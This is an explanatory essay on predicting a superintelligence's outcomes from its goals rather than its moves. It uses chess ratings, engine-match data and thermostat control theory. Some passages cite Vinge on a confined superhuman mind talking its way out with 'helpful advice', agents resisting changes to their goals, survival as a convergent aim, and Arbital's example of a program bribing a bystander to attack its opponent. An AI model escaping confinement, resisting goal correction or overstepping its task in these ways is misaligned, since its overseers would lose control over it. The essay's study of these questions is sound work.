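# Predicting what a superhuman agent will achieve without predicting what it will do

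## Why a smarter mind's moves are hard to foresee, and what is said to follow

A superintelligence is a system much better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. Writers on the subject have long disagreed about how much anyone could know in advance about a world with such a system in it. Some answer that nobody could know anything, because the system would think of things no human can think of. Others reply that a person who knows what the system is trying to bring about can forecast that it will succeed, without the faintest idea how. (A weak chess player facing a master is in much the same spot: the next move is anybody's guess, the result isn't.)

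Some people draw a further conclusion from that reply. They reason that if a superintelligence's goal is the only thing about it that we can predict, then the goal is also the only thing worth trying to control. This inference rests on half a dozen separate assumptions, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

### Vinge's wall

The idea that nobody could know anything about what a smarter mind would do owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he traces the idea to a story he could not write. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", in which scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer. The chimp accidentally gains access to every file the United States government holds. Within six hours, he has escaped from the most secure site in the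 country and deduced the existence of an unsuspected Soviet spy ring. The general who recaptures him, mostly by luck, wants nobody to try the technique on a human, "for we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we".

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the story. Vinge had meant it as practice for the story he cared about, which would have a human in place of the chimpanzee. When he later tried something like that, Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

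Vinge saw this as more than a limit of his own skill. Like most science-fiction writers, he had been taking a technology, imagining more of it, and asking how people would live with the result. That works as long as people do the inventing, but an author writing a character far cleverer than himself has to supply ideas that he is, by assumption, unable to have. Vinge remarks that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. He advised writers to keep the superhuman character offstage, or to show him as a child or in disguise.

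The SF Dictionary entry *Singularity* reproduces Vinge's recollection of first using the term "technological singularity" for this breakdown, on a scientific panel in 1982, and an extract from his January 1983 *Omni* column about it. He gave the full statement a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

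Vinge thought prediction would fail once something smarter than people took over the inventing, and he distinguished this from fast progress in general. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s about technology approaching a singularity, but Vinge read him as meaning only more of the usual progress.

It is hard to pin down how much Vinge thought people could foresee about the world after superhuman intelligence arrived. In a 1998 reply to critics whose comments the economist Robin Hanson had gathered, he made the mild claim that progress after that point would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had used the word "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, not a point where anything becomes infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhuman minds are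 unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had been growing on him for five or ten years. Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain date at all.

### Why foreseeing every move would make you as smart

Vinge's stories and analogies rest on a short argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets it out as a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But by definition no person is, so nobody can make such predictions. Yampolskiy adds that even someone who knew the system's ultimate goals couldn't name the particular steps it would take.

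The same reasoning applies to investing. Anyone who could predict each morning which shares a brilliant investor would buy could buy them too and do about as well, even without understanding her reasons. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses IBM's chess program Deep Blue to argue that programmers who write a program that plays better than they do thereby give up their ability to predict its moves.

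The argument concerns only consistently exact prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical guesses can still beat chance. Arbital restricts the principle to fields too complicated for perfect play. An ordinary adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra intelligence adds nothing there. The argument also covers only what people can foresee unaided in the time they have. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry points out that a person with paper and enough lifetimes could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and get its move right.

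### The modest claim, the extreme claim and the short reply

The claim that we can't predict a smarter mind's moves is weaker than the claim that we can't predict anything, though it is easy to slip from the first to the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished the two in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which first appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He calls Vinge's school the Event Horizon and gives it a core claim and a strong claim.

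The core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be stranger than most science fiction and different in kind, not only in its gadgets. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

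Yudkowsky also distinguishes a core claim from a strong claim in two other schools. The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. The Intelligence Explosion starts from the idea that smarter minds can build still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. For instance, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is making the kind of forecast that the strong Event Horizon rules out. He lists himself as an advocate of the Intelligence Explosion, so he can hardly think the future beyond the horizon is completely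 unpredictable.

The usual reply to the strong claim appears in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 wiki entry by steven0461 on the AI Alignment Forum. It grants that nobody can always predict what a superintelligence would do, but argues that if we can predict its goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had tried a forecast of this kind in 1998, from values alone. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the smarter the system, the harder its exact actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever it was steering towards. The name for this state of mind, Vingean uncertainty, comes from the Arbital page of that title.

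### Some terms

A plumber fixing a leak under a kitchen sink is an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions according to the results it expects from them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls this trait "consequentialism". Her goal is the state of the world she is trying to bring about, here a dry floor. A goal written as a number to maximise, such as litres of water kept off the floor, is usually called a utility function.

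An outcome class is a large set of end states. "The floor is dry by evening" covers thousands of possible evenings, some with a new pipe and some with a patched one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, points out that a class like this can be extremely vague and still have content, because a vast number of other end states, such as a puddle on the floor, would prove the forecast wrong. A plumber's customer who forecasts that the floor will be dry by evening is making an outcome prediction. Forecasting that the plumber will now reach for the wrench would be a move prediction, and the customer may be very bad at those.

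A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but it is nothing like a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and humans would fall far behind.

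A seed AI is an initial AI that can improve itself in this way, and its starting design is said to shape everything that comes after. Similarly, a workshop can use its first lathe to cut parts for a more accurate one, then use that one to make the next. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already used the term in its book-length attempt to work out how programmers could build an AI whose goals stay benevolent while it improves "enormously past the human level".

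### The goals-only inference

With these terms the argument from predictable goals to a policy of setting goals comes apart into six premises.

1. Nobody can predict the agent's moves. This is the lesson of the rejected story, extended from fiction and chess to everything a superintelligence might do.

2. An agent with enough power reaches its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the reason: the more intelligent the agent, the more resourceful it will be in pursuing whatever it pursues.

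3. We can know the goal, because the agent's makers set it. Bostrom calls this "predictability through design competence". If the designers can engineer a system that stably pursues the goal they chose, then an outsider who knows who will build it, and what they will want from it, can forecast something about its behaviour before it exists. The "if" is Bostrom's own.

4. The goal persists as the agent improves. An agent that wants a certain result now can expect less of that result if its later self wants something else, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Bostrom's name for this is "goal-content integrity". It applies to final goals only. The plumber will happily abandon a plan to patch the pipe, but not because she has stopped wanting the leak fixed. (Bostrom also describes circumstances in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose.)

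5. One agent, or one goal, decides the result. A very fast intelligence explosion is the natural way to get here, since the first seed AI to take off would leave every rival behind. Yudkowsky's 2001 book mentions, as one scenario among several that futurists imagine, a superintelligent AI that serves as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system.

6. The goal fixes everything we care about, and people can neither predict nor influence anything else. The first half makes the goal sufficient: get it right and the rest follows. The second half makes it the only handle there is.

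Not everyone whose work this argument draws on endorses all of it. Bostrom, in particular, describes a way to forecast what agents will seek without knowing their final goals. Agents with very different goals will want some of the same means, such as survival, so an observer can predict that they will seek these. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and anyone who accepts it rejects part of the sixth premise.

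Two conclusions are said to follow. The one about prediction is that people can foresee only one thing about a world run by a superintelligence, which is that it will end up in the class of outcomes the superintelligence's goal specifies. Vinge's limit on prediction still applies to how the world gets there, how long that takes and what it looks like on the way.

The conclusion about control is that people can control a seed AI only by choosing its goal before it begins to improve itself, and that work on anything else is wasted.

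The second conclusion, about control, is a different claim from the first, about prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses but can't affect them, and someone who shuffles a pack of cards changes their order without being able to predict it. To reach the conclusion about control, the argument must treat the third premise as a claim about what makers can do as well as what onlookers can know. It also needs some reason to think that the other ways of controlling a superintelligence would fail.

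In his 1993 talk, Vinge argues against relying on physical confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, some piece of "helpful advice" to the masters would turn out to open the door. He also doubts that rules built into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted versions, and competition would favour those. In his book, Yudkowsky likewise rejects any safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, because it would fail in the long run, and he thinks it prudent to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. If neither confinement nor ignorance can be relied on, most of what is left to work on is what the AI wants.

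The choice might also last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would make it possible to preserve highly detailed values and goals far into the future without losing information. Vinge agreed that humans get to set the initial conditions, and compared doing so to starting an avalanche, where a small push decides a great deal and "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

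## A chess master's win

The first two premises of the goals-only inference are that nobody can predict a stronger agent's moves and that a powerful enough agent will reach its goal. Chess is a good place to check both, because databases contain the moves of millions of games and every serious player has a rating.

### What "Kasparov is the better player" predicts

*Belief in Intelligence* opens with a puzzle about Yudkowsky's weak chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for the title. Yudkowsky can't tell their levels of skill apart. To predict either player's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so in any given position he makes the same prediction for both. He also believes that Kasparov is the better player, and it isn't obvious what that belief means if it never changes his guess about what either of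 them will do.

He answers that it changes his guess about how the game will end. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G (resigning counts as a move that leads to a lost position). The stronger someone thinks Kasparov is relative to Mr. G, the more probability they put on a win for Kasparov.

It is unusual to predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. People usually predict by starting from the present and running events forward, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes they can skip the intermediate steps. If a coin starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. But the same reasoning also gives you the coin's face after 37 minutes, whereas you can't work out Kasparov's 37th move from the forecast that he will win.

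Yudkowsky thinks he can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes Kasparov is strong enough to do it. Kasparov's goal is easy to know, since the rules of chess define winning, but the belief in his strength needs evidence. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, and that we believe he can because of his track record against ordinary masters.

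Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win mainly because of that track record. He is as sure that Mr. G wants to win as he is that Kasparov does. If he knew both players' goals and nothing about their past results, he would have no reason to favour either.

### The odds in numbers

The standard chess rating system, named after Arpad Elo, turns a player's track record into a number. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds statistical tests for cheating at chess, explains the system in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (2015). A rating depends only on the results of a player's games and the opponents' ratings. The calculation doesn't use the moves, so a forecast from ratings predicts only the outcome.

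If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

Kasparov's record rating was 2851, and Regan puts a typical grandmaster at about 2500. The 351-point gap gives Kasparov an expected score of 0.88 against Mr. G.

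Expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Kasparov could average 0.88 over a hundred games by winning 88 and losing 12, or by winning 76 and drawing 24. In the second case he never loses, but a forecaster who says "Kasparov will win" is still wrong about one game in four. It's easy to confuse the two measures. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024), a paper on predicting human moves, uses "win rate" for the expected score of roughly 75% that goes with a 200-point rating gap.

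Suppose you are good at guessing Kasparov's play, and in a game of 40 moves you gave each move he actually made a probability of 0.4. The probability you gave to the whole sequence is 0.4^40, or about 1 in 10^16. You can still be confident that he will win, because your confidence is spread over the enormous number of different games that end in a win for him.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that a programmer who wants a better-than-human chess player therefore has to write a search for winning moves. If she types in particular moves, the program will play no better than she does. When she launches the search, she gives up her ability to predict the answer, but she can still "say what is the question".

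Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. They couldn't say how Deep Blue would respond to a specific attack on its king. They did have good reason to expect its moves to steer the board towards positions that the rules define as won. (From this, Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that anyone checking the safety of a general AI would have to verify what it is trying to do.)

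Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the prediction proved accurate. They are right, but the match was close. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides on the history of computer chess, gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5 for Deep Blue. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, so only two of the six games ended in the outcome it was aiming for. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of about 58 points. The programmers could be certain what Deep Blue was aiming for and still have been quite unsure whether it would beat Kasparov.

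Today's chess engines leave much less doubt about who will win. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) lists Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3544, which is 693 points above Kasparov's best and gives it an expected score of 0.98 against him. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other. Stockfish has the same goal as Deep Blue, but the forecast is firmer because the gap in strength is bigger.

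### The same guesses about a very different player

In another 2008 essay, "Expected Creative Surprises", Yudkowsky says that intelligence is unpredictable in a different way from noise. The discussion page *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* quotes him on "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". To show the difference, he imagines a machine that picks chess moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. Arbital's version of the thought experiment uses Deep Blue and calls the random player RandomBlue.

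Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move it could make. You can make these probabilities well calibrated without knowing anything about chess. Well calibrated means that moves to which you give 5% turn up 5% of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, as at the start of a game, you can give each of them 5%.

RandomBlue is a hypothetical player that replaces Deep Blue and picks each move by a random draw from the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue's moves. If you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. So in any position, your forecast of RandomBlue's next move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and if your guesses are as poor as most people's, you expect to beat RandomBlue.

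A simplified game shows how both expectations can be right. Suppose that your opponent starts with a winning position and comes to ten forks. At each fork, two moves look equally good to you, but one keeps the win and the other loses it. You give each move a 50% chance. Deep Blue can see the difference, so it picks the right move all ten times and wins. RandomBlue tosses a coin each time, so its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. Your 50% forecasts are perfectly calibrated for both players, provided that the winning move is equally likely to be either of the two. You can't see from the moves themselves that Deep Blue's choices all keep the win.

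This is only possible because your computing power is limited. The laws of probability don't otherwise allow you to make the same forecasts for two players at every move and different forecasts for the end of the game. Suppose you have settled in advance how you will reply in each position. The probability that your opponent wins is then fixed by a sum:

P(opponent wins) = the sum, over all games the opponent wins, of the product of the probabilities of the opponent's moves in that game

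If you give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities in every position, every term in this sum is the same for both, and so is the total.

A forecaster with unlimited computing power would calculate that her move probabilities imply that Deep Blue plays badly, which she knows is false. She could then work out which moves win and shift her probabilities onto those. A RandomBlue that drew its moves from the corrected probabilities would play superbly, and she would no longer expect different results from it and Deep Blue.

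Nobody can calculate the likely result of a chess game from their guesses about each move, because even with only 20 choices per turn and 40 moves on each side, there are about 10^104 possible games. Your belief about the result has to come from somewhere else, such as Deep Blue's past games. In Arbital's terms, beliefs about the consequences of an agent's actions aren't fully contained in beliefs about the actions.

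RandomBlue gets stronger as the person supplying the probabilities gets better at chess. If Kasparov honestly wrote down probabilities for his own moves in every position, a machine drawing from them would probably beat almost any amateur. It might still lose to Kasparov, because it would occasionally draw a move that he thought he might play but would have rejected after a few more minutes' thought.

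### What a surprising move tells you

The two players also look different when one of them makes an unexpected move. Suppose you think Deep Blue has a 70% chance of winning if it moves its rook and a 30% chance if it moves its queen. You therefore give the queen move a low probability, but Deep Blue plays it.

Deep Blue chooses the move it calculates is most likely to win. So you have just learned that it rates the queen move above the rook move and every other move. You might have overrated the rook move, but that alone wouldn't explain the choice, because the queen move had to beat all the alternatives. The most likely explanation is that the queen move is much stronger than you thought. You should now expect to lose more heavily than you did before.

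If RandomBlue plays the same queen move, you learn nothing about whether the move is good, because the random draw just happened to land on an unlikely option. You still think the move was bad, and you expect to win sooner.

The update in Deep Blue's favour depends on your already having good reason to trust its judgement. If a beginner makes a strange queen move, the best explanation is usually that he has blundered. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, takes that trust to its limit. If you think X is the best move and a clearly superhuman program plays Y, he argues, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y. (He had to qualify this for the Go program AlphaGo after it lost a game to Lee Sedol, but he maintained that it holds for chess engines without amendment.)

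Yudkowsky adds that people could once explain a chess program's moves by its quirks, such as a tendency to move its queen, but those explanations stopped working as the programs improved. He suggests imagining a time machine that looks into the future and prints a move that will lead to a win. A human master without computer help should make the same forecast for a modern engine's next move as for the time machine's. The engine may still play imperfectly, but the master can't tell in advance where it will fall short.

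### How far the impossibility proof reaches

So outcome predictions can succeed where move predictions fail. How badly the move predictions have to fail is a separate question. Yampolskiy's proof, the most explicit argument for the first premise, depends on the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.

Cheating at chess illustrates that step. A player who secretly runs an engine on a phone knows what the engine would play in each position. By playing those moves, he becomes as strong as the engine.

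But he doesn't become any smarter. The proof treats the ability to make the same decisions as a property of the person, when here it belongs to the person and the phone together. Anyone with a copy of a program can predict its moves by running the copy with the same settings and the same time to think. This may not help much with a superintelligence, because running the copy would mean running a superintelligence, with whatever dangers that brings. A copy of a chess engine also needs only the current position, while a copy of an agent acting in the world would need to see everything the original will see. Still, an AI's developers do have the program, and the proof doesn't rule out their learning something by testing it.

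The proof also rules out only prediction that is exact every time. If you could guess each of a player's moves with 90% accuracy, and your errors were independent, you would get all 40 moves of a game right only about 1.5% of the time. Most people would call that player highly predictable, but you would fail Yampolskiy's test in nearly every game.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy goes further, writing that the developers of systems such as Deep Blue could predict only that the program would try to win, using any actions available to it. If he means they had no useful idea which move was coming, his claim is about how often people's guesses match an engine's choices, which chess researchers have data on.

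### How often weaker players find the engine's move

Much of the data exists because of cheating. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the international chess federation, FIDE, uses Regan's system, which is the de facto standard for detecting cheating. The system combines the player's skill with an engine's evaluations of the leading moves in each position to estimate the probability that the player will choose the engine's top move. The sum of these probabilities is the number of times an honest player would be expected to match the engine.

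Suppose the system assigns a player a 0.5 probability of matching the engine in each of 100 positions. The expected number of matches is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who matches 70 times is four standard deviations above expectation, which is around the level where the system flags a player.

*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a blog post about Regan's model, gives figures for strong amateurs. The sample contains 26,450 positions from 497 games between players rated 2040 to 2060, excluding the first eight moves of each game. The players played the engine's first choice in 12,388 positions (47%), its second choice in 18%, and its third in 9%.

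These figures measure how well an engine's choice predicts a human's, but the rate of agreement is the same in both directions. If one of these amateurs had guessed that the engine would prefer whatever move he was about to play, he would have been right 47% of the time.

Regan's 2015 slides put desktop engines at 3200 or more, at least 1,150 points above a player rated 2050. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one point in every 750 games. So he could guess almost half of the engine's preferred moves and still have practically no chance of beating it. (The positions come from games between amateurs, so he might do worse in the positions an engine would steer him into.)

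This is a problem for the first premise if the premise means that a stronger agent's next move can't be predicted at all. The amateur's guesses are far better than chance. But he can't guess right every time it matters, or he would play as well as the engine. Some of his wrong guesses are harmless, since the engine often rates two moves as equally good. Others include the moves that cost him the game, and he can't reliably tell in advance which those are.

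Predicting how often a player will do something is different from predicting individual moves. The blog post explains the difference with 50 broken stopwatches, each stuck at a different time. If you pick one at random for each of 200 runners in a mile race, the times you record might closely match the real spread of times, but the time you record for any particular runner is worthless.

A newer version of Regan's model had a similar fault. It closely matched the amateurs' overall statistics, including how often they made mistakes of various sizes. Yet in one well-known opening position, it gave almost no probability to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. A model can apparently describe players' average behavior well and still be poor at predicting their next move.

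### Are stronger players harder to predict?

According to the idea of Vingean uncertainty, an agent's actions become harder to predict as the agent gets stronger. The chess data suggest that this depends on who is predicting.

Tang and colleagues tested several programs on moves that people had played in medium-length online games. They sorted the players into three skill levels. Stockfish and Leela are built to win, so the researchers counted how often the human had played the engine's choice. Maia-2 learned from human games to predict the moves people play. The percentages below are for the strongest setting of each engine in the test.

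| Program making the prediction | Skilled players | Advanced players | Master players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The two engines predict stronger players more accurately. A strong player finds the best move more often, and engines are good at finding it too. Weaker players make many different mistakes, and knowing the best move doesn't tell you which mistake someone will make. A player's skill makes little difference to how accurately Maia-2 predicts their moves.

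Maia-2 also predicts all three groups better than Stockfish does, although it is a far weaker player. This counts against the idea that predicting a player's moves requires being at least as good as the player. Maia-2 has the better model of how people play, and a good record of someone's past behavior can make up for a lot of missing skill.

The highest accuracy so far in predicting human moves is 57.1%, achieved by the Maia-3 model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The test used 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after either player had run short of time. At that rate, and again treating errors as independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about 1 in 5 billion. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which used simpler statistical models, found that accuracy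 fell around the 50th half-move (a half-move is one player's turn), when players are usually in the complicated middle part of the game.

None of these studies tests the case that matters most for the first premise, where a weak predictor faces a much stronger agent. The closest evidence is the 47% match between amateurs and an engine. Monroe and colleagues also mention earlier research in which neural networks trained on a strong engine's output reached grandmaster strength. That partly supports Yampolskiy, since a network that learns to reproduce an engine's judgement becomes a strong player. It also shows that imitation can reach that level without the look-ahead search that the engine relies on.

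The overall pattern is probably something like this.

A player much weaker than you is hard to predict because you can't tell which mistake they will make. A player at about your own level is easier to predict, since you notice the same moves. Prediction probably gets harder again once the player is well above you, because more of the best moves are ones you would never have considered.

### When there is only one good move

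Some moves are easy to predict however strong the player is. In one position from Regan's data, Black has just captured a pawn and White can recapture with a pawn, a knight or a bishop. In the 155 games in the database that reached this position, White recaptured with the pawn 151 times and with the knight four times. A beginner could have guessed most of those moves, and would probably do just as well predicting Stockfish's.

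In other positions the only good move is hard to see. A master will find it but a beginner may not, so the master is more predictable to an observer who has also found it. An observer who hasn't will be surprised by the master's move. Strong play is easier to predict when good moves are scarce, but only for people who can recognise them.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is an extreme case. If your opponent has two noughts in a row and the third square is empty, everyone can see that you have to block it unless you can win at once. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

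Even in tic-tac-toe, you can't always predict a perfect player's next move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, so a perfect player might start anywhere. This uncertainty doesn't come from the player being smarter than you, since you also know that every opening move is good enough and could have played any of them yourself.

The second premise fails here too. If a superintelligence plays noughts and crosses against a competent adult, you know that it wants to win, but the right prediction is a draw. You can predict the result from the stronger side's goal only if extra skill can affect the outcome of the game.

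Regan's 2015 slides describe a way to measure how much room a game leaves for differences in skill, which he credits to László Mérő. You count the steps from a beginner to the champion, where a player at each step has an expected score of about 75% against a player one step below. Chess has 11 steps, from a rating of 600 to 2800. Regan puts draughts at about 10 and Go at more than 20. Noughts and crosses would have hardly any, because most people learn to play it perfectly as children.

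All of this assumes that the players stick to the game. Arbital gives the example of a program that uses its own transistors as a radio to get onto the Internet, then offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent in the face. The human's perfect knowledge of noughts and crosses would not help predict that.

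## A driver, a thermostat and a pinball machine

Predicting a result without predicting the steps is possible with taxi drivers as well as chess masters. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is confident that they will get to the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

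To make this forecast, he only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. He doesn't need a map, or even to know where the drive starts. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that such abstract knowledge is enough.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, saw nothing remarkable in predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. He told Yudkowsky to learn control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats and cruise controls.

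### Why the temperature is easier to predict than the switch

If Kennaway sets his thermostat to 20 °C, he can predict the room's temperature for as long as he likes. He can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He can only guess that it will run more at night than by day, and less when the room is full of people and their computers.

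The temperature is predictable because the heating compensates for anything that would have changed it. When the sun comes in through the window, the heating runs less, and when someone leaves a door open, it runs more. The disturbances therefore affect when the heating switches on and off instead of affecting the temperature.

The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby used the same idea to choose between two water-baths, in a 1956 passage that *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 7* (2019) reproduces. He tests each bath for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record he can't use to infer what heat or cold reached it.

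He could learn a great deal from a record of when that bath's heater ran. So someone with a weather forecast and a guest list could predict much of a thermostat's switching, and a passenger with a map could guess many of the driver's turns. Without that information, they fail to predict the actions because they lack facts, whereas a weak player watching Kasparov can see the whole board but lacks skill. Vinge's principle is only about lack of skill. Kennaway's explanation of why the result is predictable covers all three cases, because in each one something chooses its actions to suit the situation and produce the result.

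A thermostat can do this without any intelligence. Kennaway, in *Without models*, gives the rule that a simple controller follows:

output = constant × (reference − perception)

The reference is the temperature on the dial and the perception is the sensor's reading. The rule contains no description of the room and no forecast of the weather. An ordinary thermostat is even simpler, switching the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Several commenters objected that the device works because its designer understands heating. Kennaway agreed that the designer needs that understanding, but pointed out that the thermostat, once installed, runs without it.

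He also asks what happens if someone warms the thermostat with a candle. The sensor still reads about 20 °C while the room gets colder. The thermostat keeps its own sensor at the set temperature, which normally keeps the room there too. So to predict an outcome from a system's goal, you have to know exactly which quantity the system is correcting.

The idea that purpose consists of correcting errors goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

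Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that when a person decides to drink from a glass of water, they choose a purpose and the muscle movements follow automatically. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the gap between the present state and the goal. This includes the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo but not that of a clock, which was built for a purpose but whose hands aren't heading for any final position.

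They also describe how correction can go wrong. If a machine that chases a moving light overshoots badly, its next correction will be bigger, and it may swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings further and further as he brings a glass to his lips, until the water spills. The patient's goal is clear, but it would be wrong to predict from it that he will get his drink.

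### Targets, starting points and disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) describes the mechanism in general terms. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction.

One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. Another is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. You can change the guess while the program is running, and it will still arrive at 1.414.

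Most physical systems aren't like this. If you move one ball while several are rolling around a billiard table, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit.

In these terms, predicting an outcome means claiming that the system has started inside its basin and that nothing will knock it out. Flint stresses that every basin has an edge. Thoroughly scrambling the contents of the chamber, for example, would leave no builders to repair the damage. Yudkowsky's passenger assumes that his friend will meet nothing much worse than a closed road.

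### The same goal at −10 °C

Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and has a heater that can supply up to 2,000 watts. The temperature settles when the heater replaces exactly what the room is losing:

heater power = 100 × (room temperature − outdoor temperature)

If it is 5 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C takes 1,500 watts, so the heater runs three-quarters of the time. At 0 °C it takes 2,000 watts and the heater never switches off. The heater can't keep the room more than 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so when it is −10 °C outside, the room settles at 10 °C.

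| Outdoor temperature | Share of the time the heater runs | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0% | 25 °C |
| 15 °C | 25% | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | 75% | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 100% | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 100% | 10 °C |

The thermostat's goal is 20 °C in every row. Someone who knows only the goal will get the middle three rows right and the other two wrong. To get all five right, you also need to know how powerful the heater is, how quickly the room loses heat, and that there is no air conditioning.

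When it is −10 °C outside, turning the dial up to 25 °C has no effect. The heater is running at full power, so the room stays at 10 °C. To warm it, you could buy a bigger heater, insulate the walls or invite ten friends over. If each friend gives off 100 watts, the total heat rises to 3,000 watts and the room returns to 20 °C. The heater's behaviour is also now easy to predict, because it is always on.

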